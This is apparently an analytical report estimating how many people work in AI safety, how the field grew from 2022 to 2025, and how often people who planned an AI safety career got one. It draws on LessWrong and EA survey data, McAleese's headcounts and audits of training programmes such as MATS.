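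Screwtape was surprised again. As a former programmer, Screwtape could see a sense in which programmers form a community, but considered that very different from a Dungeons & Dragons group or an old church. Five answers out of at least 175 is under 3%, but most people would find it odd to name their profession as the most important community in their life. For these five, AI safety seems to combine a cause and a group of friends, and perhaps a job. The answers don't show that they were paid to work on AI safety, since a volunteer or a student who spends every weekend with alignment researchers could answer the same way.

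### Does safety work at a frontier company count?

Even a direct question about AI safety work would leave room for dispute, because people disagree about which jobs count. The hardest cases are jobs at frontier companies, which build the most capable AI models. These companies employ some people solely to test models for dangerous behaviour or find ways to make them safer, but they also develop the systems that many people in the field consider the main source of the danger.

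One argument for counting safety jobs at AI companies is that looking for signs of deception in a new model is the same kind of work whether the employer is a company, a university or a charity. Staff inside a company can also examine a model before its release, and may be able to delay the release or change how the model is trained. If every safety researcher left, the company might build the same model with fewer people checking it.

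The argument against AI safety work is that it can also speed up AI development. Training models on human feedback was partly an alignment technique, but it also helped make chatbots good enough to sell. A safety team can help its employer move faster by reassuring customers and regulators. If so, a researcher who sincerely wants to reduce the risk may still add to it overall.

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff at these companies to quit. His advice is about employers, which is a slightly different question from how to classify a job. Someone could agree with him and still say that the people who stay are doing AI safety work, just in the wrong place. People who reject his advice might still want company staff counted separately, because their pay and independence differ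 from those of researchers elsewhere.

Much of the dispute is over whether the main aim of the job, the employer or the worker has to be reducing the risk. If the job's aim counts, an alignment researcher at an AI company qualifies and an engineer who makes the company's models faster doesn't. If the employer's aim counts, critics of the companies would exclude both. If the worker's aim counts, both could qualify, since the engineer may have joined in the hope that a careful company would reach powerful AI first. The job's aim fits this report's definition best, but survey respondents are likely to judge by their own motives.

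An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose 20 of the 41 people who chose AI in the 2024 census were involved in AI safety. Five of them worked for charities, universities or government institutes, seven worked for frontier companies, and eight were students. Suppose also that six people in policy or support jobs outside the companies had chosen a different field. The share of the 267 respondents who work in AI safety then depends on who counts:

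| Who counts | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff outside frontier companies | 5 | 1.9% |
| Also policy and support staff outside them | 11 | 4.1% |
| Also safety staff at frontier companies | 18 | 6.7% |
| Also students of AI safety | 26 | 9.7% |

The highest figure is five times the lowest, although nobody in the example has changed jobs. This report's definition gives 6.7% because it includes policy and support staff, classifies each job by its own aim, and excludes students.

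The definition would also affect how a later survey measured the response to Bengio's appeal. If all seven company researchers moved to charities and continued the same research, a count that excludes frontier companies would rise from 11 to 18, an apparent increase of nearly two-thirds in the size of the field. A count that includes the companies would stay at 18.

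## How did the growth of AI safety as a profession change the picture?

About 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, roughly three times as many as in 2022. As the field grew, the share of effective altruists with a career in mind who planned on earning to give fell from about a third in 2014 to about a fifth in 2024. Most LessWrong respondents approved of the forum's turn towards AI. The surveys mostly can't show whether the people who used to donate to AI safety now work in it.

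### How large is the field?

Stephen McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) listed the organisations working on AI safety and estimated how many full-time researchers each one had. The most reliable source was a web page naming an organisation's researchers. Otherwise McAleese asked people who worked there, counted the people who had written its safety publications, or used LinkedIn's staff figures. Two people working 20 hours a week counted as one full-time researcher. The total was 277 technical researchers and 86 people in governance, policy and other non-technical research, which McAleese rounded up to 400.

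McAleese made a second count for *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. The table shows both counts alongside older estimates that McAleese had collected from the news site Vox, the charity 80,000 Hours and its co-founder Benjamin Todd.

| Year | Estimate by | Technical | Non-technical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Todd | about 30 | – | – |
| 2020 | Vox | about 50 | – | – |
| 2022 | Todd | about 100 | – | – |
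| 2022 | 80,000 Hours | – | – | about 300 |
| 2022 | McAleese | 277 | 86 | 363 |
| 2025 | McAleese | 604 | 500 | 1,104 |

The technical estimates for 2022 range from 100 to 277. That gap is more than half the growth between McAleese's two technical counts, so a trend based on different people's figures could be badly wrong.

McAleese estimated that there were 99 to 558 technical researchers in 2022 by adding up the low estimates for every organisation and then the high ones. This assumes that all the errors run in the same direction. If they were independent, the range would shrink to about 200 to 375. The right range is probably between these two, because a stricter definition of safety work would lower many of the estimates at once. One reader applied a stricter definition to an early version of the non-technical list and counted about 55 people instead of 93, after removing groups with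 no full-time researchers and most of the staff of a security think tank. McAleese accepted some of these changes.

The largest entry on the technical list, with 80 people, covers independent researchers, participants in training programmes, and master's and doctoral students in AI safety. The list is an inaccurate count of AI safety careers because it includes students and leaves out administrators and recruiters. About a fifth of the 277 people worked for OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic.

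Between the two counts, technical staff grew by about 30% a year and non-technical staff by about 80%. The second rate is hard to believe, and much of the apparent growth probably comes from a wider search in 2025. The 2022 list covered 12 non-technical groups and counted their researchers, while the 2025 list covers 49 organisations and includes advocacy.

McAleese's own figure for technical growth is lower, at 21% a year, because his 2025 analysis counts each organisation's present staff for every year since its founding. DeepMind, for example, has 30 safety researchers in the data for 2025 and therefore also for 2010, when the company began. This makes the early field look too big and its growth too slow. A reader who had been around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing such research that year, compared with about 50 in the data, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high.

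The 2025 total may be too low. Another reader thought dozens of organisations were missing, and McAleese promised to add those the reader had named. A third noticed that each revision had raised the estimates for earlier years, and suggested the true number might be 50% to 100% higher than the current count. At least one error inflated the total, because one organisation appeared twice in the technical list, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other.

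If the total grew by 21% to 45% over the following year, it would have reached about 1,300 to 1,600 in 2026, before any correction for missing organisations. The 45% is the total's yearly growth between the two counts, so it includes the effect of the wider search.

### When did the jobs appear?

In 2022, McAleese gave starting years for 18 technical organisations and groups, nine of which had begun in 2021 or 2022. These nine, which included Anthropic, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, employed only about a quarter of the technical researchers, so older institutions did much of the early hiring.

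There were also few training places. One reader of the 2022 estimate said that MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, had 31 fellows and about six mentors that summer. The number of researchers listing "AI governance" as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025. McAleese expected the field to keep growing partly because effective altruist funding had risen so much. In 2024 the foundation Open Philanthropy, one of the main funders, planned to double its spending on global catastrophic risks within a few years.

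In the 2016 LessWrong census, 79 respondents worked in or studied AI. Todd estimated that there were about 30 technical safety researchers worldwide the following year. Even if all of them had taken the census, most of the 79 must have been students or worked on some other kind of AI. By 2023 the safety field was large enough that the respondents who worked in AI could all have worked in safety, though there is no reason to think they did.

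Other AI work was growing quickly too. A reader of the 2025 analysis pointed out that OpenAI had gone from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000.

### From giving money to doing the work

When there were only a few dozen jobs in AI safety, most people who cared about it could help only by donating. Hurford and colleagues found that 34.1% of those who named a career in the 2014 EA Survey said they were aiming to earn to give. Many respondents had yet to act on this aim. Only 84 of the 813 effective altruists in the sample had given a tenth of their income the year before, and the median gift was $450.

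Donations from ordinary supporters didn't pay for many researchers. In the 2016 LessWrong census, 100 people reported giving a total of $141,793 to MIRI. If, for illustration, a researcher cost $100,000 a year, those donations would have paid for less than a year and a half of one person's work. A donor with the right skills could have contributed about as much by working at MIRI, as long as somebody else could pay the salary. When large funders arrived, that became a realistic choice for more people.

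By 2024, 15% of EA Survey respondents named earning to give as their main career strategy. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 34.1%, because the 2024 form also let respondents say that they were still deciding (14%) or weren't focusing their career on doing good (about 10%, judging from the separate figures for highly engaged and less engaged respondents). Excluding these two groups, about 20% chose earning to give. The share therefore fell between the 2014 and 2024 samples, but by less than the raw figures suggest.

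The share of people earning to give may have stopped falling. The same calculation gives about 14% for 2022, if the share of people not focusing their career on doing good was the same that year. Some effective altruists welcomed the rise between 2022 and 2024, since plenty of work still needed funding. But the 2024 survey had about 40% fewer respondents than the 2022 survey. If the published percentages apply to everyone who answered the gender question, about 331 people were earning to give in 2022 and 287 in 2024. The percentage could have risen simply because fewer people with other plans took the survey.

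Commitment to the movement is now associated more with direct work than with donating. In 2024, highly engaged respondents were much more likely than the less engaged to name full-time work on a cause as their main way of doing good (42.4% against 11.7%), and much less likely to name giving (17.4% against 37.8%). Part of this gap comes from how the survey measures engagement. Its description of the highest level mentions working at an organisation aligned with effective altruism, so taking such a job moves someone into the highly engaged group.

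The question about main ways of doing good was new in 2024, so the figure for full-time work can't be compared with an earlier one. The question also covers every cause, and charities for global health and animal welfare hire effective altruists too, so the growth of AI safety can explain only part of the move away from earning to give.

### Where did the workers come from?

McAleese's 2022 estimate cites the best evidence that effective altruism supplied much of the early workforce. In 2021, about 450 of roughly 2,000 highly engaged effective altruists were working on AI safety. That is more than the 363 people McAleese found in the whole field a year later, so the two figures must use different definitions. Many of the 450 may have been students, part-timers or people in support roles. If only half had full-time research jobs, they would still have held about 62% of the positions on McAleese's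 list. Some of the 450 may have become interested in AI safety before joining the movement.

Effective altruists probably make up a smaller share of the AI safety field now. Even if nobody left the field after 2022, two-thirds of the people counted in 2025 joined later or were missed by the first count. In 2024 McAleese suspected that AI safety was growing faster in universities than in new effective altruist organisations.

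In 2024, AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists who did not do technical alignment work. It donated $40 to charity for each eligible response. The company recruited nearly everyone through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, so the survey can't show how many alignment researchers have no connection with either site. It also separated the two groups by design, since effective altruists who did technical alignment work were supposed to take the researchers' questionnaire.

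The two groups differed in ways that suggest the researchers were more than a technical branch of effective altruism. About 55% of the researchers described themselves as politically progressive to some extent, compared with about 80% of the effective altruists. Most of the researchers were under 30, while most of the effective altruists were over 30. The researchers also scored lower on valuing compassion and higher on valuing liberty.

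One person who started the survey but gave up objected that the sample probably left out busy, senior people. They found the form long and many of the required questions uninteresting, and expected others in the field to react the same way. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the researchers had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. The form took about 15 minutes, so the $40 donation worked out to $160 an hour.

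The reply shows that most of the sample did alignment work seriously, but it doesn't answer the point about seniority. Only about 40% of the researchers had been involved for two years or more. In a field that grows by 30% a year and loses nobody, about 59% would have been there that long. Either many people leave, or newcomers were more likely to answer. Google DeepMind, which has one of the largest safety teams, was also missing from the published list of employers, but respondents could choose not to name their employer.

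Researchers' answers to some questions seem to vary with experience. A respondent who explored the survey's public data found that about 55% of the researchers who had published a paper supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, compared with about 75% of those who hadn't. This respondent had heard about the survey through AI Safety Camp, a training programme, and wasn't sure that "alignment researcher" described them.

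Interpolating between McAleese's counts gives about 400 to 470 technical researchers in 2024. The roughly 100 funded people in AE Studio's sample would be between a fifth and a quarter of them, which is a good response for an open survey but leaves out most of the profession.

### What did readers think of LessWrong's turn to AI?

The forum's AI content grew along with the profession, and most of its readers approved. Asked in the 2023 census whether the heavy AI content had been good for the world, respondents gave an average answer of 6.7 out of 10. Of the 452 people who answered, 95 chose 9 or 10 and 19 chose 1 or 2.

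The 82 census respondents who worked in or studied AI can't account for this result on their own. Even if all of them answered and chose 6 or higher, at least 68% of the other respondents must have done so too.

Readers can approve of AI posts without enjoying them. When Screwtape asked for the best and worst things about LessWrong, AI content was a common answer to both questions. In 2024, a summary of the worst features, which Screwtape made with a language model, again included complaints about too much AI content. Screwtape also admitted tuning out most of the AI posts, and supposed that somebody else tuned out everything except them. A reader who tunes out AI posts could still think they are good for the world and rate them 8.

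The average probably overstates support among everyone who used the forum before the change. Readers who disliked the AI posts enough to leave had little reason to take the census in 2023, while people who had come for those posts could express support for them. The question also has no earlier version, so the figures can't show whether opinion changed as the number of AI posts grew.

### Did people change jobs, or did the respondents change?

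The share of respondents who work in AI could rise because long-standing members changed jobs, because newcomers already worked in the field, or because AI professionals became more likely to respond relative to other people. If they instead became relatively less likely to respond, the surveys would understate the growth.

Turnover was high on LessWrong. According to *2022 Survey Results*, the average age stayed at 27 from 2009 to 2014 and was 28 in 2016. It would have reached 34 by then if the same people had kept answering and nobody had joined. It rose by only two and a half years over the next seven-plus years, to 30.5 in 2023. Of the 525 people who said how long they had been in the community, 290 (55%) had joined within the past five years, after the 2016 census.

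The share of respondents in AI rose from 3.5% in 2016 to 15.6% in 2023, which could reflect newcomers already in the field, older members moving into it, or both. If the share among older members had stayed at 3.5%, about a quarter of newcomers would have to be in AI to produce the 2023 figure. If newcomers and older members were equally likely to be in AI, about one in eight older members must have moved into it. Both scenarios are plausible. The census asked about both field and years in the community, so anyone with the public data could compare the two groups. A difference between them would be good evidence of how the growth happened, although some older members may have worked in AI before joining.

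The EA Survey can track some people over time, because Rethink Priorities can recognise respondents who log in or give the same email address again. Of 3,199 people from the 2022 survey, about 730 (23%) also appeared in the 2024 data. David Moss of Rethink Priorities used these matches to answer a reader who thought that scandals had driven left-wing members away. Among returning respondents who had been on the left, 27% had moved to the centre-left, close to the 29% fall in the left's share of the whole sample. Left-wing members were not clearly more likely than centrists to disappear from the data. Most of the political shift therefore came from people changing their minds.

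The same method would show how many students and donors later took jobs in a cause they cared about, but the published career figures compare whole samples. The median age in those samples rose from 25 in 2014 to 31 in 2024, and undergraduates fell from 17.7% of respondents in 2020 to 9.4% in 2024, so some of the move into full-time work is probably people finishing their degrees. Part of the rise in age, though, is because newer members joined when they were older, at about 28 on average, compared with about 25 for the oldest cohorts.

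**Non-response** is harder to test, because people who skip a survey leave no record of their jobs. McAleese's counts allow a rough check. About 61 of the 82 census respondents in AI in 2023 were probably not students. Even if all 61 had worked in technical safety, they would have been about a sixth of the field at the time. The equivalent figure for late 2024 is about a fifteenth, mostly because the census had half as many respondents. The share of respondents in AI barely changed, so there is no sign that AI workers in general became less willing than others to take part.

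Safety researchers could still have stopped taking the census while other AI workers took their place, and the results would look the same. A long form gives busy people a reason to stop. Even among people who reached the end of the 2023 census and rated its length, 43% gave it 4 or 5 out of 5, where 5 meant "way too long". After Screwtape cut about a third of the questions, the figure fell to 30%.

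## How many who planned an AI safety career got one?

Nobody has measured this for rationalists. The nearest figure comes from a 2022 course on AI alignment. Of the participants who wanted to work in AI safety and weren't yet doing so, at least 28% had entered the field about two years later. Some more selective programmes report figures of 70% to 90% for their alumni, but they picked the applicants who looked most promising, and most publish no response rate.

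### What an answer needs

A conversion rate is the share of people stating an intention who are later found to have carried it out. To calculate it, a researcher needs a dated plan from each person and then, some years later, a check on what the same person does now. The check can be a second survey or a search of public profiles, which also finds people who ignore surveys. Two separate samples can't establish the rate, because even if 20% of one year's respondents plan an AI safety career and 20% of a later year's respondents have one, everyone who planned one may have failed to get it.

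No rationalist survey has published a comparison of people's plans for AI safety careers with what they later did. Some responses to the LessWrong census can be linked across years, because the form has a space for an optional key that people can reuse. Screwtape inherited the key from earlier organisers and kept it because it sometimes makes these links possible, but was interested in whether exposure to LessWrong makes people more rational.

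The key could show how many people who were once students or worked in another field later chose "Computers (AI)". But only about 145 of the 2024 respondents had taken an earlier census, and some of them will have left the key blank or forgotten it. The census also can't be used to calculate a conversion rate, because it has no question about whether people plan to work in AI safety.

The EA Survey is better suited to answering this question because its organisers can match some respondents across waves. In the 2019 wave, Rethink Charity asked respondents which cause they were working on and which they wanted a career in. AI risk came second on both lists, behind improving rationality, decision-making and science. Anyone with access to the private data could look in later waves for the people who wanted a career in AI risk in 2019, and could do the same for LessWrong members alone.

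In the 2019 report, 280 (32%) of the 887 people who had applied for a job at an EA organisation or planned a career at one had worked at one. This is only a rough conversion rate, because it comes from a single survey that didn't follow people over time. It counts someone who had worked at an EA charity for years and meant to stay as both a planner and a success, and it leaves out anyone who had wanted such a job in 2016 but dropped the idea without applying. Both problems raise the rate, while including people who had formed their plan a month before the survey lowers it. The figure also covers jobs in every cause, not just AI safety.

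### The 2022 alignment course

The best evidence comes from AI Safety Fundamentals, a series of courses later run by the training organisation BlueDot Impact. Its 2022 alignment course drew 450 applications and accepted 342 people. The application form asked about career plans and experience in AI safety, so the organisers had a record of what people intended at the time. They judged that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety.

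In 2024 the organisers looked up every participant online and sent an alumni survey. They counted 123 people (36%) who were working on AI safety roughly full time, 105 more than at the start. Of those 105 people, 85 had said on the form that they wanted to work in AI safety. The other 20 had planned a different career or hadn't planned one.

The organisers didn't publish how many of the 219 people who stayed outside the field had also wanted to enter it. If all 219 had, the conversion rate would be

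85 / (85 + 219) ≈ 28%,

and if fewer had, it would be higher. Suppose the wish was as common among the 219 as among the 105 who got in, at 81%. Then about 177 of them had wanted an AI safety career, and the rate would be 32%. That would mean people with a plan did no better than people without one. If planning helped at all, the true rate was above 32%.

The share among those who planned an AI safety career may not have been much higher. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights* covers a survey of 61 people about the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, which was announced on LessWrong among other places. The vast majority said they would look for a job, internship or fellowship after the course. If the 2022 participants were similar, most of the 219 had also wanted to enter the field.

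This follow-up has a big advantage over an ordinary alumni survey because its denominator includes everybody who took the course, and the organisers searched for people who didn't reply. They still had to decide from blog posts and LinkedIn pages who was doing AI safety work, and they had an interest in finding many such people. They would probably have counted a person with no online presence as outside the field. "Roughly full time" work could also be unpaid, so some of the 123 may have been students or independent researchers without an AI safety career as this report defines it.

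### What other training programmes report

*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) is an evaluation specialist's audit of 17 AI safety training programmes. Only two had published the response rate of the survey behind their results. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group, and none had set its measures of success before a cohort began. The table gives figures from the audit and from the programmes themselves, newest first.

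| Programme | Date of figure | People covered | In AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASR Labs | by 2026 | alumni | 90%, including security |
| MATS | 2026 intake | alumni who graduated before 2025 | 80%, including security |
| Talos Fellowship | by 2026 | 83 alumni | 70% |
| BlueDot Impact | 2026 | graduates, within six months | 25% in "impactful roles" |
| MATS | 2024 | 72 of about 157 alumni | 78% |
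| 2022 alignment course | 2024 | all 342 participants | 36% |

Thomas-Walters found the LASR figure only in recruitment posts and the Talos figure only in an appeal for donations. BlueDot Impact advertises that a quarter of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months. According to Thomas-Walters, it doesn't say how many people the percentage covers or define such a role, so a job at an animal charity might count. Thomas-Walters began the audit with an AI search and checked the results against the live pages. The audit prompted another programme, ML4Good, to publish its own impact assessment, with a response rate and an estimate for people who hadn't replied.

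MATS, the programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, applied its 80% figure to alumni in general in one call for applications, but only to those who had graduated before 2025 in another. The narrower claim is easier to believe, since recent graduates may still be looking for work or finishing a degree.

A survey of MATS alumni in the third quarter of 2025 drew 123 responses, a response rate of 28% if it went to all of the roughly 446 people the programme had taught by about then. The results are hard to use, partly because the table and text in MATS's write-up disagree. The table puts between 83% and 100% of each cohort at AI safety organisations, while the text gives 50% to 80% or more. For the latest cohort, the table has 94% at a safety organisation and 100% at a frontier company, which is possible only if nearly everybody fell into both categories. MATS also warns that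 engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to reply, and treats the results as an upper limit on the programme's effect.

The 2024 survey is clearer. MATS heard from 72 (46%) of the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control (keeping AI systems in check even if they are misaligned), and 29% were doing alignment research independently. Together they make up the 78% in the table. Whether the independent researchers have a career in AI safety depends on whether someone pays them, and the published percentages don't separate people with grants from people living on savings.

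The count also depends on how work at frontier AI companies is classified. Chris Clay reviewed the profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, the largest such collection Thomas-Walters knew of. About 30 of them (4.5%) worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams. Clay had sorted the profiles quickly and without a formal definition of AI safety work, so another analyst could easily count these people either as working in AI safety or as working outside it.

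### What happens when people don't reply

Suppose 1,000 people say they plan an AI safety career, and five years later 400 of them answer a follow-up survey, of whom 240 have an AI safety job. That is 60% of those who answered, but if nobody who didn't answer got an AI safety job, the rate for the whole group is only 24%.

In general, if a share r of the group replies, a share c of the people who reply have converted, and a share d of the people who don't reply have converted, the overall rate is

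r × c + (1 − r) × d.

A survey measures r and c but gives no information about d. With r at 40% and c at 60%, the result can lie anywhere in a wide range:

| Assumed conversion among the 600 who didn't reply | Total converted | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 240 | 24% |
| 30% | 420 | 42% |
| 60% | 600 | 60% |
| 80% | 720 | 72% |

The first row is a lower bound and is probably too pessimistic. People who failed to find a job may well avoid a survey about it, which would put d below c. But researchers with demanding jobs may also have no time for the survey, so even the last row isn't absurd.

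For the 2024 MATS survey, counting everyone who didn't reply as outside the field cuts the rate from 78% to 36%, and counting them all as inside it raises the rate to 90%. Leaving out independent researchers lowers the 36% to 22%. MATS said at the time that it was separately looking up where each of its alumni worked, since this is usually public. If the later 80% figure comes from that search, it is more trustworthy than the survey.

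This problem would be worse for linked EA Survey respondents. In the 2022 and 2024 surveys, 23% of the 2022 respondents could be matched, so even if all of them had got the jobs they planned, the lower bound on the share who succeeded would be 23%.

### Why alumni do better than everyone who wanted in

MATS had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 programme and made about 120 offers, an acceptance rate of 5.5%. An automated screen removed people who clearly fell below a minimum standard. A language model then scored the remaining applicants' materials, and in the empirical research track the top 600 or so went on to apply to particular mentors. Research skill counted for half of that score, technical ability for 35% and soft skills for 15%, and employers look for much the same things.

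People who come through such a process would have had better prospects than the average applicant even if the programme had taught them nothing, so their results overstate how often people who want an AI safety career get one. If, for example, 80% of the 120 people with offers and 20% of the 2,080 others ended up in the field, the rate for all applicants would be 23% (96 plus 416 people out of 2,200). If none of the others got in, it would be 4.4%. Neither rate counts people who intend to have such a career but never apply anywhere.

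The programmes in the table fit this account. The 2022 course accepted 76% of its applicants, and 36% of its participants were in the field two years later. MATS has been much more selective and reports about twice that share. The whole difference can't be attributed to selection, because MATS fellows also do 12 weeks of full-time research with a mentor, and a good project or reference may get them hired.

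Thomas-Walters suspects that programmes credit themselves with results that come from selecting motivated people. In the 2024 survey, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that motivated might well have gone into alignment research anyway. An outside assessment of AI Safety Camp, another of the audited programmes, made the same point about its participants, who were already interested in the subject.

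In the discussion under the audit, Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme mainly aims to get talented people into the field faster, and that its strongest applicants would presumably have gone elsewhere if they had a better option. Kidd cited alumni's estimates from the 2024 survey, in which 10% said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months and 14% said by one to six months. Others answered that participants' opinions are weak evidence of what would have happened without the programme.

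A conversion rate depends on how soon people are hired and when the follow-up takes place. If a programme gets people hired at 25 who would otherwise have been hired at 27, they would count as conversions due to the programme in a follow-up at 26, but by 28 they would have been hired anyway.

### Follow-ups of career advice

The careers charity 80,000 Hours advises people directly, so it would be well placed to compare their plans with their later jobs. For 2015 and 2016, it counted 46 people who wanted to work on AI safety research, were concerned about existential risks, had studied a relevant quantitative subject and had switched towards that work because of its advice.

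These 46 cases are changes of plan. A reader asked how senior the people were and suggested a scale from undergraduate to professor, because an undergraduate who means to do a doctorate is years away from a research job. Todd estimated that the whole field had about 30 technical researchers in 2017, which would mean that at least a third of the 46 had no full-time technical post by then. Most may still have been studying, and the field has since grown enough to employ them all, but there is no published count of how many it did employ.

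80,000 Hours describes its aim as relieving the most pressing skill shortages in the world's most pressing problems, so by its own standards a changed career plan is an intermediate result. It has also recommended candidates to employers, and it reported that in 15 of the resulting placements the employer hadn't otherwise been considering the person it hired. Thomas-Walters found no other organisation that had come close to checking this. The report is good evidence that the advice helped 15 people get particular jobs, but it doesn't cover the people who took the advice and weren't hired.

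### Not trying and not being hired

A person who planned an AI safety career and doesn't have one may never have applied, or may have applied and been turned down. The conversion rate is the product of two shares:

share who apply × share of applicants who get a job.

A rate of 30% could mean that everyone applied and 30% succeeded, which would point to a shortage of jobs or skills. It could also mean that only 30% applied and all of them succeeded, which would point to the rest having changed their minds.

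In the 2019 EA Survey, 1,756 people named barriers to deeper involvement in effective altruism. Of these, 514 (29%) said there weren't enough job opportunities that fit them, and 410 (23%) said it was too hard to get an EA job. But about half of the people who gave the second answer had no plan to work at an EA organisation. Some of them may have given up because it looked too hard, in which case competition reduced the number of people who tried as well as the number who succeeded.

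Rethink Charity also looked at who had applied to EA organisations and who had worked at one after applying. People with a higher degree, an EA conference behind them or coaching from 80,000 Hours were more likely to have applied. LessWrong members were not clearly more or less likely to have applied than others. Among applicants, far fewer characteristics were associated with having worked at an EA organisation. The main ones were having organised an EA event and belonging to the EA Forum, but people could have done either after getting the job.

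Half of the 1,877 people who described their career plans in 2019 named only one path. Rethink Charity thought this might partly explain why rejection was so discouraging for people who had set their hearts on an EA job.

Of the MATS alumni who answered in 2024, 54% had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Among those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. The other 46% of respondents include people who didn't apply, perhaps because they were busy with a doctorate, and people who didn't get past the first round. One respondent had been applying for AI safety positions "for years now" and had begun to doubt that they would make a difference.

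**Competition for training places** has become much tougher. In an earlier comment, Kidd put the MATS acceptance rate at about 15%, nearly three times the rate for summer 2026. Kidd added that many rejected applicants were very proficient researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety. A fellowship isn't a job, and applicants MATS rejected may have joined another programme or found work directly.

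Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from research programmes in 2026. That is about twice the number of people McAleese counted in the field in 2025. At the growth rates given earlier, the field would add roughly 230 to 500 jobs a year. If every new job went to a new fellow, between 9% and 25% of the fellows would get one.

This is probably too pessimistic. McAleese's count leaves out some organisations, people leave jobs that then need filling, and many fellows are students who aren't looking for work yet. Some graduates are also counted more than once, since 139 of the 647 alumni in Clay's data (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Even so, most of the 2026 fellows seem unlikely to find a full-time job in AI safety within a year. The 80% that MATS reports for people who graduated before 2025 may be a poor forecast for current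 graduates.

The field can be short of workers and still turn most newcomers away. Żurek's review found shortages of senior mentors, experienced operations staff, grantmakers and people who can build up the field, roles that a 23-year-old who wants to do alignment research can't fill yet. Thomas-Walters knew of no public test of whether the field lacks suitable people or the capacity to employ them, and suggested looking at how long vacancies stay open and how often employers readvertise them.

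Some rejections are also close to chance. A senior researcher looked back at early assessments of 60 junior AI safety researchers and found that the ratings had changed by a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. One of the two strongest performers had at first been rated "below average". Someone with experience running ML4Good's courses agreed that the last person admitted is much like the first person rejected, but expected the three best participants in a class of 15 to achieve more than the other 12 combined. They also couldn't recall a low-rated participant who became one of the best. If both observations are right, selection is better at predicting who will excel than who will get any job at all, and many rejected applicants could do the work.

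### People who leave effective altruism

Some people never carry out their plans because they lose interest in the whole movement. Benjamin Todd, in *More empirical data on 'value drift'* (2020), counted people as having dropped out only if they had stopped engaging with effective altruism and had also stopped working on paths that the community commonly considers high-impact. The last part of *Retention in EA* compares Todd's estimates with figures for other causes and communities:

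| Group | Dropped out within five years |
|---|---|
| Highly engaged, enthusiastic and socially integrated effective altruists | 10% |
| The 2,000 most engaged effective altruists | 20% |
| Engaged by their own account but not socially integrated | 30% |
| Giving What We Can members not otherwise involved | 40% |
| Vegetarians | 14% to 26% |
| People who signed up for Freedom Summer, the 1964 civil rights campaign | 15% to 51% |
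| Highly involved members of Southern Baptist megachurch youth groups | 54% |

AI safety is one of the high-impact paths, so nobody who dropped out by Todd's definition could have an AI safety career. If all of the 2,000 most engaged people had planned to work in AI safety, then by Todd's estimates at most 80% could be doing so five years later. The real rate would be well below that, because someone who works for an insurance company and goes to an EA meetup every month doesn't count as having dropped out.

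Other estimates are less encouraging. Among one long-time member's contacts, about half had drifted away after five years, including roughly 30% of the more dedicated people and 60% of the rest. Most of them had been confident that they would stay altruistic. People often left when they moved from university into work, changed cities, married or had children, and someone who plans an AI safety career at university will face most of these changes.

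Estimates of how many people stay in effective altruism differ widely by method, even within the EA Survey. Matching email addresses finds only about 16% of respondents again after four to five years, while comparing how many people from each joining year still take the survey suggests that about 60% remain. Most of the gap is probably due to people changing their email addresses or not filling in the survey, so counting every missing address as a departure would greatly exaggerate the losses. Follow-ups of career plans would have the same problem.

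People also leave because they can't find a way to contribute. In the 2019 EA Survey, 27% of respondents knew someone who had become disengaged, and 28% of those respondents gave a lack of opportunities to put effective altruism into practice as the reason. So a rejected job applicant could later appear in the data as someone who lost interest.

### Intentions in general, and intentions to give

A gap between plans and actions is normal. In a 2006 meta-analysis, the psychologists Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments that had changed some people's intentions and then measured what they did. Intentions shifted by 0.66 standard deviations on average, and behaviour by 0.36, a little over half as much. These figures compare average changes between groups, so they don't show what share of people carried out their plans. Webb and Sheeran also found that intentions had less effect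 on behaviour when people had little control over it. People who plan an AI safety career have only partial control, because an employer has to agree to hire them.

Unlike getting a job, donating doesn't require anyone else's agreement. Effective altruists' plans to give are also better documented than their career plans. In the EA Survey, respondents reported how much they gave in the previous year and how much they expected to give in the current one. Rethink Priorities' *Donation* chapter on the 2020 survey compares these amounts in two ways, with opposite results.

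| Comparison | Difference at the median | Difference at the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Same people in successive surveys | gave about $60 more than planned | gave over $1,000 more |
| All respondents in each survey | gave about $450 less than planned | gave over $2,000 less |

Only a small share of respondents could be tracked from one survey to the next. They may have been unusually reliable, since people who keep their promises might be more willing to come back and report on them. The comparison of all respondents is also flawed because it includes newcomers' low earlier gifts. The truth could lie anywhere between the two results. The share of people who planned an AI safety career and then got one can be calculated only from tracked respondents, so if career plans follow the same pattern, that share would look too high.

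Earning to give combines a career plan with a plan to donate, since it means taking a well-paid job and then giving large amounts. In the EA Survey covering 2014 donations, 316 people said this was their career plan. They gave $2.72 million in total that year, an average of about $8,600 each. But the median gift among the 236 who weren't students was about $783, less than the median for non-students in general.

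This is partly because many were putting off giving on purpose. The median gift was $1,933 among the 112 non-students who thought it better for them to act now, and $131 among the 59 who thought it better to invest first and act later. Even $1,933 is only about 2% of a $100,000 salary, far below the large donations the plan calls for.

The 59 hadn't broken any promise by 2014. A single survey can't distinguish someone who spends five years building up savings or a career before giving from someone who will never give. The same is true of the quarter of effective altruists who said in 2024 that they were mainly building skills for later. Only following up with the same people would show who was preparing and who would never act.
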